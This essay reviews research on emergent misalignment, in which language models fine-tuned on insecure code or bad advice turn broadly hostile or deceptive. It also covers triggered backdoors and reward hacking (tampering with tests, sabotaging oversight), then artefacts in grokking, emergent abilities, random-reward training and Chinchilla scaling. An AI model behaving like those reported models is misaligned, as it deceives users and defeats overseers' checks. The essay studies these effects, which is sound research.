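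Another possibility is that training on insecure code undid the model's safety training and left it jailbroken, meaning that it no longer refused anything. The team made jailbroken models for comparison by fine-tuning GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests. These models complied, but they didn't show the same broad misalignment when asked harmless questions. The models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to harmless questions but still refused most harmful requests, which fits the early test in which the model refused to give a napalm recipe.

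One of Nature's referees still thought that earlier work explained the result. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that refusals depend on a single direction in a model's internal activity, a pattern that researchers can add or remove. The referee argued that training on a narrow dataset could therefore easily make a model stop refusing in general. The team answered that complying with harmful requests differs from volunteering harm, and the jailbroken models are good evidence for this.

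The third control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for code with security holes, for instance to teach a computer security class. Models trained on this version showed essentially no misalignment, so the insecure code alone can't be the cause.

This control also answers a referee's objection that words in the code such as "exploit", "kill" and "payload" might have pushed the model towards villainous language. The control models trained on exactly the same words. The team also replied that "exploit" and "kill" never appear in the dataset, and that "payload" appears five times in 6,000 examples, always in an ordinary function call.

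Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intention behind an answer. Secretly giving a novice dangerous code is malicious, whereas giving it to a teacher who asked for it is helpful. The referee offered a less anthropomorphic explanation, in which the harmless wording of the teacher's request outweighs everything else in the example. The control is consistent with both explanations, because it shows that the wording of the request matters but not how the model uses it.

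The team also trained models to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger, such as a certain word. These models gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. Because the same network behaved well without the trigger, general damage from fine-tuning can't explain its misalignment.

### Numbers instead of code

All these experiments used code, so the effect might have been a quirk of programming data. To test this, Betley and colleagues built a dataset in which the user asks the model to continue a list of numbers. They generated the answers by telling GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", then removed this instruction from the training file. The resulting 14,927 number sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

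Models fine-tuned on these sequences also became misaligned, but the effect depended heavily on the format of the questions. It was strongest when the team put a few numbers before each question and asked for a short list of words in reply, so that the exchange looked like the training examples.

A referee wanted this experiment moved to an appendix unless the team added controls. The team then trained two more sets of models, one on numbers GPT-4o had produced without special instructions and one on numbers it had produced when told to be helpful. Both sets had misalignment rates at or near zero in every question format, so neither continuing lists of numbers nor the odd format of the questions is enough to cause the effect.

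### Models without safety training

Many people suspected that emergent misalignment was a side effect of the safety training that companies give chat models, because a model that has learned to separate good behaviour from bad might easily switch from one to the other. If so, a base model should be immune, since it has been trained only to predict text.

The team tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model from Alibaba. After fine-tuning on code, the model answered every question with code, so the team placed each question inside a half-finished web application for the model to complete. In this setting, base models trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, unlike those trained on secure code.

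This test is harder to interpret than the others because the setting closely resembles the training data. One answer displayed a pop-up message saying "join my cult", which is both a security hole and a misaligned reply. The team raised the coherence cut-off from 50 to 95 and checked by hand that most of the remaining answers contained something worse than insecure code. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI provided stronger evidence when they found the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and could answer questions normally.

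### Repeated seeds and a graded measure

An effect that appears only after a score crosses a cut-off could be partly an artefact of the cut-off, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued about other language model abilities. Betley and colleagues therefore also used a graded measure. They gave the model the start of an answer, such as "You could consider hiring a", and compared the probabilities of "therapist" and "hitman" as the next word.

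They trained the chat version of the Qwen model with five seeds on insecure code and five on secure code, and tested a saved copy every 10 steps. In both groups the probability of the bad continuation changed quickly at first. After about 40 steps, it kept rising in the models trained on insecure code but levelled off or fell in those trained on secure code. The difference is therefore not due to one lucky run or to the cut-off at 30.

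The team considered whether this was a form of grokking, since the models began to learn the coding task before the broader change became visible. Two further runs suggested it wasn't. Removing weight decay made no difference, and training longer left the probability of bad answers roughly level.

### The survey of expectations

People tend to overestimate how well they could have predicted a result once they know it. One of Nature's referees called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising", while another thought it "readily explicable" from earlier findings. Both already knew the result, so we can't infer from their comments what researchers would have predicted.

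The team avoided this problem by surveying researchers before release. Respondents rated how surprising they would find each result on a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones. The other results provide a comparison, because some people rate everything as surprising. Overall, respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility towards humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 post by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, calls the survey evidence of an "alarming gap" in the understanding of alignment.

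The survey has weaknesses. Evans called it "a little survey" in the interview with 80,000 Hours and gave no number of respondents. He also described the task as predicting the result. That is harder than rating a list, because people may fail to think of an outcome but still find it unremarkable when someone suggests it. A rating of "surprising" isn't a probability, so the survey doesn't measure how unlikely respondents thought the result was.

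The survey shows that researchers' ideas about fine-tuning were missing something. Their surprise does not make the result more likely to be real, and according to the usual advice, it should have made the team more suspicious of a bug.

### Replications

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* fine-tuned GPT-4o on the original file with the original settings, then asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. The model replied that it would make kindness and understanding mandatory and set up a global network of empathy centres. The paper concludes that the model had lost its filter rather than its values. But one friendly answer is weak evidence, because even the original fine-tuned model gave normal answers most of the time.

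Other groups changed the data and the models. Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to the original questions were misaligned, and more than 95% were coherent. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The team released its code, data and trained models.

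The *Peer Review File* also gives figures from Chua and colleagues, who trained models on subtly harmful advice. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 48% of the time after training on the medical advice, 40% after the legal advice and 51% after the security advice. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, the figures were 18%, 5% and 14%. The replication was not fully independent because Betley and Evans belonged to both teams.

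Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects from health to car maintenance. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which is further evidence that villainous vocabulary doesn't explain the effect. They also mixed good examples into the training data. With insecure code, the effect appeared only if at least 75% of the examples were bad, but with medical advice 25% was enough. A company could therefore cause the effect by accident with a dataset in which most of the advice is sound.

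In all these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the model harmful answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model instead learns from rewards for its own attempts. It may learn reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to earn the reward without doing the task properly. For example, a programming model might tamper with the tests that check its code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists reward hacking among the established causes of emergent misalignment. It cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who reported such misalignment after reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training that companies use for their real models.

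Results on reward hacking are mixed. When Wang and colleagues trained models on examples of reward hacking in real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. How broadly the misalignment generalizes probably depends on what the model learns from the reward hacking as well as on the hacking itself.

### Why would narrow training spread so widely?

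In a talk on the work of Betley and colleagues, Evans offered a simple explanation for emergent misalignment. An ordinary helpful assistant is unlikely to write insecure code for a novice, but a malicious one is quite likely to. Each training step that makes insecure code more probable can therefore also make the assistant slightly more malicious. The model could learn to be malicious only when writing code, but nothing in the training data rewards it for behaving well in other contexts.

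Wang and colleagues looked for this general malice inside models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. Training on bad data strengthened several features, the most important of which was a "toxic persona" feature that also responds to toxic speech. Others responded to sarcasm and to deliberately bad advice. Strengthening or weakening these features made the model more or less misaligned.

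Soligo and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method. They calculated an average difference in a misaligned model's internal activity, which gives a direction, and found that removing this direction reduced misalignment. They also measured the cosine similarity between directions from models trained on different datasets. This is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Most of the similarities were above 0.8, which suggested that one direction might control the effect in all the models.

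*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues against this idea. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The team also tested whether removing one model's direction from another would repair it. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. A single direction therefore can't explain every case, although each model may still have one of its own.

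Li and colleagues propose that the harm spreads according to similarity. They took 822 questions that real users had asked chatbots and that could be answered harmfully. For each question, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the training examples. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model rate how evil its answers were.

The closer a question was to the training examples, the more evil the answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean that every more distant question got a less evil answer. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the nearby questions weren't simply ones that invite evil answers. The relationship for single questions is probably weaker than −0.73, because the team averaged questions in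 groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of the network that gave the strongest correlation.

They next changed the format of the training data without changing its content. For example, they rewrote medical advice as small programs and insecure code as replies to a person asking for advice. Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Data in the form of advice, which more closely resembles the test questions, caused more misalignment. This may partly explain why bad advice causes more misalignment than insecure code in openly available models.

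The team also tested the idea that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona. If it did, a fine-tuned model should behave like an ordinary model told to be evil. In three of four models, the instruction did not produce the strong correlation between distance and evil that fine-tuning did. In the fourth, Olmo, the correlation was about −0.65 with both methods. These results count against a complete change of character, but they are compatible with a toxic persona that becomes more active when a question resembles the training data.

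Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary, predictable generalisation. Their method predicts which questions will get the worst answers from an already misaligned model, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code makes a model hostile to humans instead of merely careless. Even if the survey respondents had known all about similarity between prompts, that hostility could still have surprised them.

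### A cure that depended on answer length

Wang and colleagues reported that a small number of good examples can undo most of the misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how robust this repair is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and measured misalignment throughout.

The model became misaligned in the first phase, as expected. In the second, just 40 examples of safe advice sharply reduced the rate of misalignment. More surprisingly, the model stayed aligned in the third phase, as though the safe advice had made it immune.

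But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and retraining on risky advice made the model misaligned again. The immunity was an artefact of how they had built the dataset. Other comparisons of good and bad training data could have the same problem, because careful advice tends to be longer.

Rao and colleagues also failed to reproduce a claim by Turner and colleagues that misalignment begins with a sudden turn in the direction of the fine-tuned parameters. They saw one spike, at about step 200, but it didn't coincide with a rise in misaligned answers and didn't recur in later phases. Despite their title, they accept that emergent misalignment exists. Their results weaken claims about how easily it can be reversed and what happens in the parameters when it starts, though these results come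 mainly from one model and one dataset.

### Misalignment from harmless data

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic problem in *Position* by showing that models fine-tuned on harmless data also gave misaligned answers. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 statements of unpopular taste in art, music, colours and the like, 5.88% of its coherent answers to the eight original questions were misaligned. After fine-tuning on 200 answers about dung, manure and similar subjects, the figure was 4.52%. An earlier study had found 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code.

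A rate of a few per cent in a small model is therefore poor evidence that it has learned malice from malicious data. Any unusual data might weaken its safety training or damage it in other ways. The first model shows signs of damage, since the team had to discard 282 of its 1,200 answers (nearly a quarter) as incoherent.

Unusual data might also explain the original result. The secure-code control doesn't rule this out, because secure code is ordinary. The jailbroken models are better evidence against it. Readily complying with harmful requests is very unusual for GPT-4o, yet training on it did not cause the same broad misalignment. The rates of 20% and 50% are also far above anything Gupta and colleagues got from harmless data, though they didn't try that data on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

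In their other experiment, they took one fixed set of answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes and changed only how the judge scored them.

| Judge and method | Misaligned, if scores exactly on a cut-off don't count | Misaligned, if they do count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, most likely score | 3.72% | 9.62% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score | 8.02% | 12.87% |

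Judge models tend to give round scores, so many answers score exactly 30, the cutoff for misalignment. Whether these answers count as misaligned can change the result more than the choice of judge does. Counting them raised the misalignment rate of a model trained on legal advice from 26.87% to 42.00%. Weighted averages avoid this problem because they almost never equal exactly 30, and Betley and colleagues used them from the start.

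Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies used the same scoring. A difference of a few points between two papers may come entirely from using different judges. Comparisons within one study are much more reliable because the same judge scores the fine-tuned models and the controls.

### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark that replaces the single rate with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, hostility to humans, flattering the user and inventing facts. It has 3,202 test items, and two judges from different companies score every answer.

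The team adopted a strict definition from Hao and Andrews's *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026). A harmful answer counts as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it and both the question and the harm lie outside the subject of the training data. For example, if a model trained on insecure code writes malware, that does not count.

The benchmark scores the increase in a harmful behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible. If a model showed the behaviour in a fraction r of its answers before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score is (r′ − r)/(1 − r). A rise from 0% to 50% gives 0.5, and so does a rise from 60% to 80%. This makes behaviours with different starting rates comparable, but it can make a modest rise look large when a behaviour was already common, as deception was.

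The team fine-tuned each of eight openly available models on 13 datasets. The table shows the average results and the change in the models' scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

| Model | Average shift towards misalignment | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
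| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Some of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, because a less capable model produces more falsehoods even if it is no more misaligned. But Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability and had a much smaller shift, so lost ability can't be the whole explanation.

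The table also casts doubt on the claim that larger models are more susceptible. Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, and almost none in the small GPT-4o mini. They used this pattern to defend the word "emergent", which researchers use for abilities that appear only in larger language models. Turner and colleagues had also found that the rate of misalignment rose with size in two of their three model families. In the benchmark, however, Qwen3-8B shifted slightly more than Qwen3-32B, and the two Gemma-3 models shifted by almost the same amount. Size may matter within some families and under some training settings, but larger models aren't more susceptible in general.

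Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the old single rate predicted the overall amount of change well, and its rank correlation with the average shift was 0.84. But it was much less useful for predicting which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the eight original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

Averaged over the eight models, the insecure code that started this research produced a rate of 0.00 on the original questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A replication with these models and settings that used only the original eight questions would have reported no effect. This doesn't contradict Betley and colleagues, who had found the effect much weaker in open models.

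Domingues and colleagues trained each combination with only one seed, so some of the differences between models may be luck. The near-zero score for Qwen3.8-27B may also be due to their fine-tuning method, which left an important part of that model's unusual design unchanged.

Luck is a less likely explanation for the difference between good and bad training data. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the team also trained control models on the same requests with good answers, and these models hardly shifted. Betley and colleagues had found the same contrast between insecure and secure code, using one judge and a much smaller set of questions.

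## Surprising results that turned out to be errors or artefacts

Some surprising results shrink or vanish when researchers look more closely. Safe advice seemed to make a misaligned model immune until Rao and colleagues evened out the length of the answers, and the apparent double descent of random forests came from joining two experiments on one axis. A different check exposed the problem in each of the four cases below: repeating runs with many seeds, rescoring the same answers, testing on newly made problems, and refitting published data. A smaller real effect remained in two of these cases, the sudden abilities of large language models and the gains from random rewards.

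### A wall, a thread count and a graphics card

Claims about what causes or prevents grokking can be false, even though grokking itself is real. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained an 11,856-parameter language model on arithmetic with one-digit answers, such as (a + b) modulo 10. A typical run took about a minute, so Ootani could repeat experiments with many seeds. A run counted as a success if its accuracy on held-out questions ever reached 70%.

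In early results, the model never learned (a·b + c·d) modulo 10, which looked like a limit of such a small network. Changing the number of processor threads that shared the arithmetic also seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 55%, and training on a graphics card instead of an ordinary processor seemed to cut it from 95% to 45%.

The thread count could plausibly matter. Threads split a long sum into parts, so their number changes the order in which the computer adds the terms, and rounding can make the result depend on that order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding loses the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Tiny differences like this can grow over thousands of training steps.

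To test this, Ootani trained 300 pairs of networks on (a + b) modulo 10. The networks in each pair had the same seed, and therefore the same data, example order and starting parameters, but one was trained with one thread and the other with four. In 49 pairs, one network succeeded and the other failed. With seed 57, the best test accuracy was 80% with one thread and 0% with four. With seed 132, it was 25% with one thread and 100% with four.

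These changes mostly cancelled out. Four threads turned 28 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures, so 81 of the 300 networks succeeded with four threads and 74 with one. If the thread count made no difference on average, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 21 would occur 39% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of about 2 percentage points for one thread to about 7 for four, which excludes a drop close to the original 40 points. The graphics card effect also disappeared. In 100 pairs, 86 networks succeeded on the processor and 85 on the card, although the outcomes differed in 19 pairs.

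A finding of no effect is convincing only if the measurement can detect a real one. Ootani tested the measurement by varying weight decay, which was already known to affect grokking. The success rate was 20% without weight decay, 90% at a strength of 0.1 and 0% at a strength of 1.

Ootani attributes all three false findings to chance differences between seeds, but chance doesn't explain the wall. All ten seeds had failed, and more seeds would probably have failed too. Runs did succeed when Ootani changed the settings. The failed runs had trained on about 8% of the 10,000 possible questions. With 20%, 4 of 10 seeds succeeded, and with 30% all 10 did. Ootani also reports successes after raising the weight decay.

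The amount of data needed depended mainly on the number of possible answers. With 20% of the questions, all ten seeds succeeded modulo 8, compared with four modulo 10. Replacing the formula with (a + b)(c + d) barely changed either result.

Another experiment split the task between two networks, one for multiplication and one for addition. Trained on 80 examples each, the pair succeeded with all ten seeds, whereas a single network trained on 160 examples of the full task always failed. The pair had an advantage because 80 examples cover 80% of the 100 possible one-digit sums, while 160 cover only 1.6% of the full task. The addition network often just memorised its sums. With one seed, the pair got 97% of questions right when the final sum was in the training set and 10% when it wasn't.

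The addition network might have had an advantage because it was given the intermediate results. Ootani therefore trained a single network to output those results too, using 160 examples of the full task. It still failed with every seed, so the coverage of the examples mattered more than the extra information.

These runs only loosely fit the usual meaning of grokking, since the networks generalised soon after fitting their training sets. Ootani also found no sign of the circular representations of numbers that Nanda and colleagues had seen, so this network may add differently. It is still unknown whether larger networks are as sensitive to rounding. But the experiment with paired seeds shows how easily someone could mistake luck for a cause when success and failure are both common.

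### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. If that is right, a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

Schaeffer and colleagues attributed such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability p, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p⁵, which is 3% when p is 0.5 and 59% when p is 0.9.

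A language model's loss usually falls smoothly as the model grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss per digit halves with each tenfold increase in size. At a loss of L per digit, the model gives each correct digit a probability of e^(−L), so its chance of getting every digit of a five-digit answer right is e^(−5L).

| Relative model size | Loss per digit | One digit right | All five right | Average wrong digits |
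|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 13.5% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 36.8% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 60.7% | 0.5 |

A small test exaggerates the jump. The smallest model in the table answers about one question in 3,000 correctly, so it would have a 71% chance of scoring zero on a test of 1,000 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models more arithmetic questions, even the smallest did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring.

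The team also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Two of its 39 scoring methods accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had listed. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly. The other marks a multiple-choice question as right only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. If there are two options, raising the correct one's probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from zero to full marks.

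The team then rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, and the sudden jumps in their performance disappeared. For two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probability for the correct option and 1. In the example, this score improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created the effect on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted how many photographs each of the same networks reconstructed with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger ones. This is strong evidence that the scoring method alone can produce such a jump.

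"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" doesn't prove that the choice of scoring method produced every reported jump in ability. Only four GPT-3 models were available, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which is too few to rule out a sudden change between two sizes. The paper claims only that the earlier reports were probably a mirage, and accepts that large language models might still have emergent abilities.

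All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice. A bank transfer with one wrong digit is wrong, so a model may suddenly become useful for such a task even if its accuracy on each digit improves gradually. A graded score can still give advance warning of this.

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that larger models may do better on many tests because they are better at picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. If so, researchers may be counting one general skill as many separate abilities. Rescoring doesn't address this objection, because it tests how suddenly models learned something rather than what they learned.

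A sharp rise in an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence of a sudden change inside a model, but some sudden changes are real. Baherwani and colleagues saw a jump during training, and Zhao and colleagues found two clusters of addition networks. Both results remained under continuous scoring.

### Better maths from random rewards

Developers often use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) replaced these rewards with ones that had little or nothing to do with correctness, including rewards decided by a coin toss.

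They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It had answered 49.4% of them correctly before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the final answer in a box | 13.8 |

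In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, co-author Nathan Lambert recalls that the team hypothesised that, if the results held, something "funky" must be going on with Qwen. When they tried other model families, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Correct rewards did improve the OLMo models, so the training itself worked.

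One difference was that Qwen often wrote Python code while solving a problem, although it couldn't run it. It did this in 65% of its answers, of which 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in 95.6% of its answers. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, roughly half the actual gain.

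Shao and colleagues also got much of the gain without training. Making Qwen begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, though the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Random rewards had apparently made Qwen use a method it had already learned, rather than teaching it new mathematics.

#### Had the model seen the test?

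Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that benchmark problems had leaked into training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, whose problems were released after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced any exactly. Qwen had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training.

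To test whether leakage caused the gain, Wu and colleagues trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic problems it couldn't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

But the new problems also differed from MATH-500 in that they involved long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, and the team had to give partial rewards for answers that were nearly right. A habit of writing code in a familiar format might help less with such problems even if leakage played no part. The original study had found a similar contrast on a more comparable test, AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than the models. Rewards other than those for correct answers changed accuracy on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

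Some of the original gain may also have come from underestimating the starting model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found that most of the papers had reported much lower scores. Wu and colleagues found that changing the prompt format alone raised Qwen's starting score, and that much of its apparent improvement came from adapting to the format, which can add many points without making a model better at mathematics.

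#### Can random rewards push in one direction?

Rewards assigned by coin toss favour no answer on average, so the resulting updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues proposed that the training algorithm, GRPO, nevertheless favours answers the model was already likely to give. GRPO uses clipping, which stops rewarding further increases in a word's probability once that probability has grown by 20%. A word with a probability of 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%. A word with a probability of 85% would reach it at 102%, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its increase. Qwen already wrote code in many of its answers, so this bias might have made it write code more often.

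When the team turned clipping off, they no longer saw the same steady improvement, but the results varied widely between seeds. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO with two algorithms designed to follow the average reward without the bias from clipping. With random rewards, performance stayed flat under the other two algorithms. Under GRPO it rose with one seed and fell with another, so a single run could have suggested either that random rewards help or that they hurt.

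In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disputed the role of clipping. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of words, and they calculated that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than that of the ordinary random updates. Performance often improved when they turned clipping off, and runs with clipping sometimes got worse.

They also saw gains in a Llama model trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model. This weakens the idea that only Qwen models benefit, but it doesn't exclude leakage, because there were signs that both the original Llama model and its teacher had been trained on MATH-500. Chen and colleagues cite a smaller Qwen model as evidence against leakage, because it had probably been trained on the test too but didn't improve much.

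They suggest that random rewards do less damage to models that are already strong. If n of a model's G answers are correct, random rewards reduce the push towards correct answers by an average of n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, this is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But correct rewards would have provided a push of exactly this size, so random rewards cancel all of it on average. The formula can explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but not why they improve.

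#### What remained of the effect

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that leakage isn't the whole explanation. It used newly generated arithmetic problems and two copies of an OLMo model saved during its original training, one at the end of general training on web text and the other shortly after the developers switched to more specialised data.

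Both copies trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later copy had written the answers, its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points from 13.5%, while the earlier copy's rose by 2.9 points from 2.5%. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from what each copy had already learned.

The average gains were far smaller than the best ones. The later copy gained only 4.5 points on average with answers from the earlier copy, but its best run reached 80%. Reporting only that run would have greatly exaggerated the effect.

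In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random words and symbols. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The random text contained no problems to learn from, so the instruction probably brought out an ability the model already had.

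This effect is real, but much smaller than learning mathematics from random rewards would be. *Mirage or Method?* similarly finds that such results depend on whether the model was already good at the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the cause unresolved, because the competing studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* says that the gains in Qwen need not reflect improved ability. It recommends random rewards as a control, since a new training method that does no better than random rewards has probably taught the model very little.

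### Error bars that would need 600,000 training runs

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger language model and more training text. They trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

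They reached this conclusion by three methods, one of which fitted a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. For a given compute budget C, the loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). If a is 0.5, N and D should grow at the same rate as the budget increases.

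Hoffmann and colleagues reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for *a*. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found this interval implausibly narrow. The formula also implied that Chinchilla should have been trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods. With the same compute budget, that would mean a model of about 37 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, instead of 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

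Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a figure in the paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and the computing power used to train it, and the dot's colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They fitted the formula to 240 of these models, leaving out five with unusually high losses.

| Quantity | Original fit | New fit |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
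| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter for Chinchilla | about 70 | about 20 |

The replication's 80% confidence interval for a was about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the one Hoffmann and colleagues reported. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of training runs, so making it 50 times narrower would take 2,500 times as many runs as the replication's 240, or 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

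After the first version of the replication came out, one of the lead researchers on the original study confirmed the cause. To fit the formula, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the unknown numbers to reduce the total error, and stops when further changes make too little difference. The original team's code averaged the error over the models instead of adding it up. With over 400 models, this made each measured improvement more than 400 times smaller, so the optimiser stopped too early.

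The same mistake produced the narrow error bars. To estimate the uncertainty, the team had fitted the formula many times to random samples of the data and measured how much the results varied. Each fit stopped close to where it had started, so the results were nearly identical.

Rounding made the published formula even less accurate. The paper gave β as 0.28, but comments in its source file contained a more precise value, 0.2849. For a training set of 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the last term of the formula about 13% too large. Correcting the rounding removed most of the visible mismatch with the data, but Besiroglu and colleagues kept looking because the remaining mismatch was still far too large to be due to chance.

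The false precision disappeared, but the main advice was now better supported because the third method agreed with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later changed parts of the original analysis to see how much the conclusions depended on them, and found that the advice still applied.

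## What scientists do with unexpected results, and what senior researchers advise

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in the early 1990s watching biologists at work, because published discoveries can't show how scientists usually treat unexpected results. The biologists blamed most unexpected results on their methods, but they followed up the majority and often changed their theories when the results recurred.

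### Recordings of laboratory meetings

In *How scientists think*, Dunbar describes his study of four leading laboratories at one American university. He spent four months getting to know the scientists and found that many new ideas arose at weekly laboratory meetings, where one member presents recent results and the others question them. He recorded these meetings and interviewed the presenters before and after. Interviews alone would have been unreliable because the scientists often couldn't remember how they had reached an idea.

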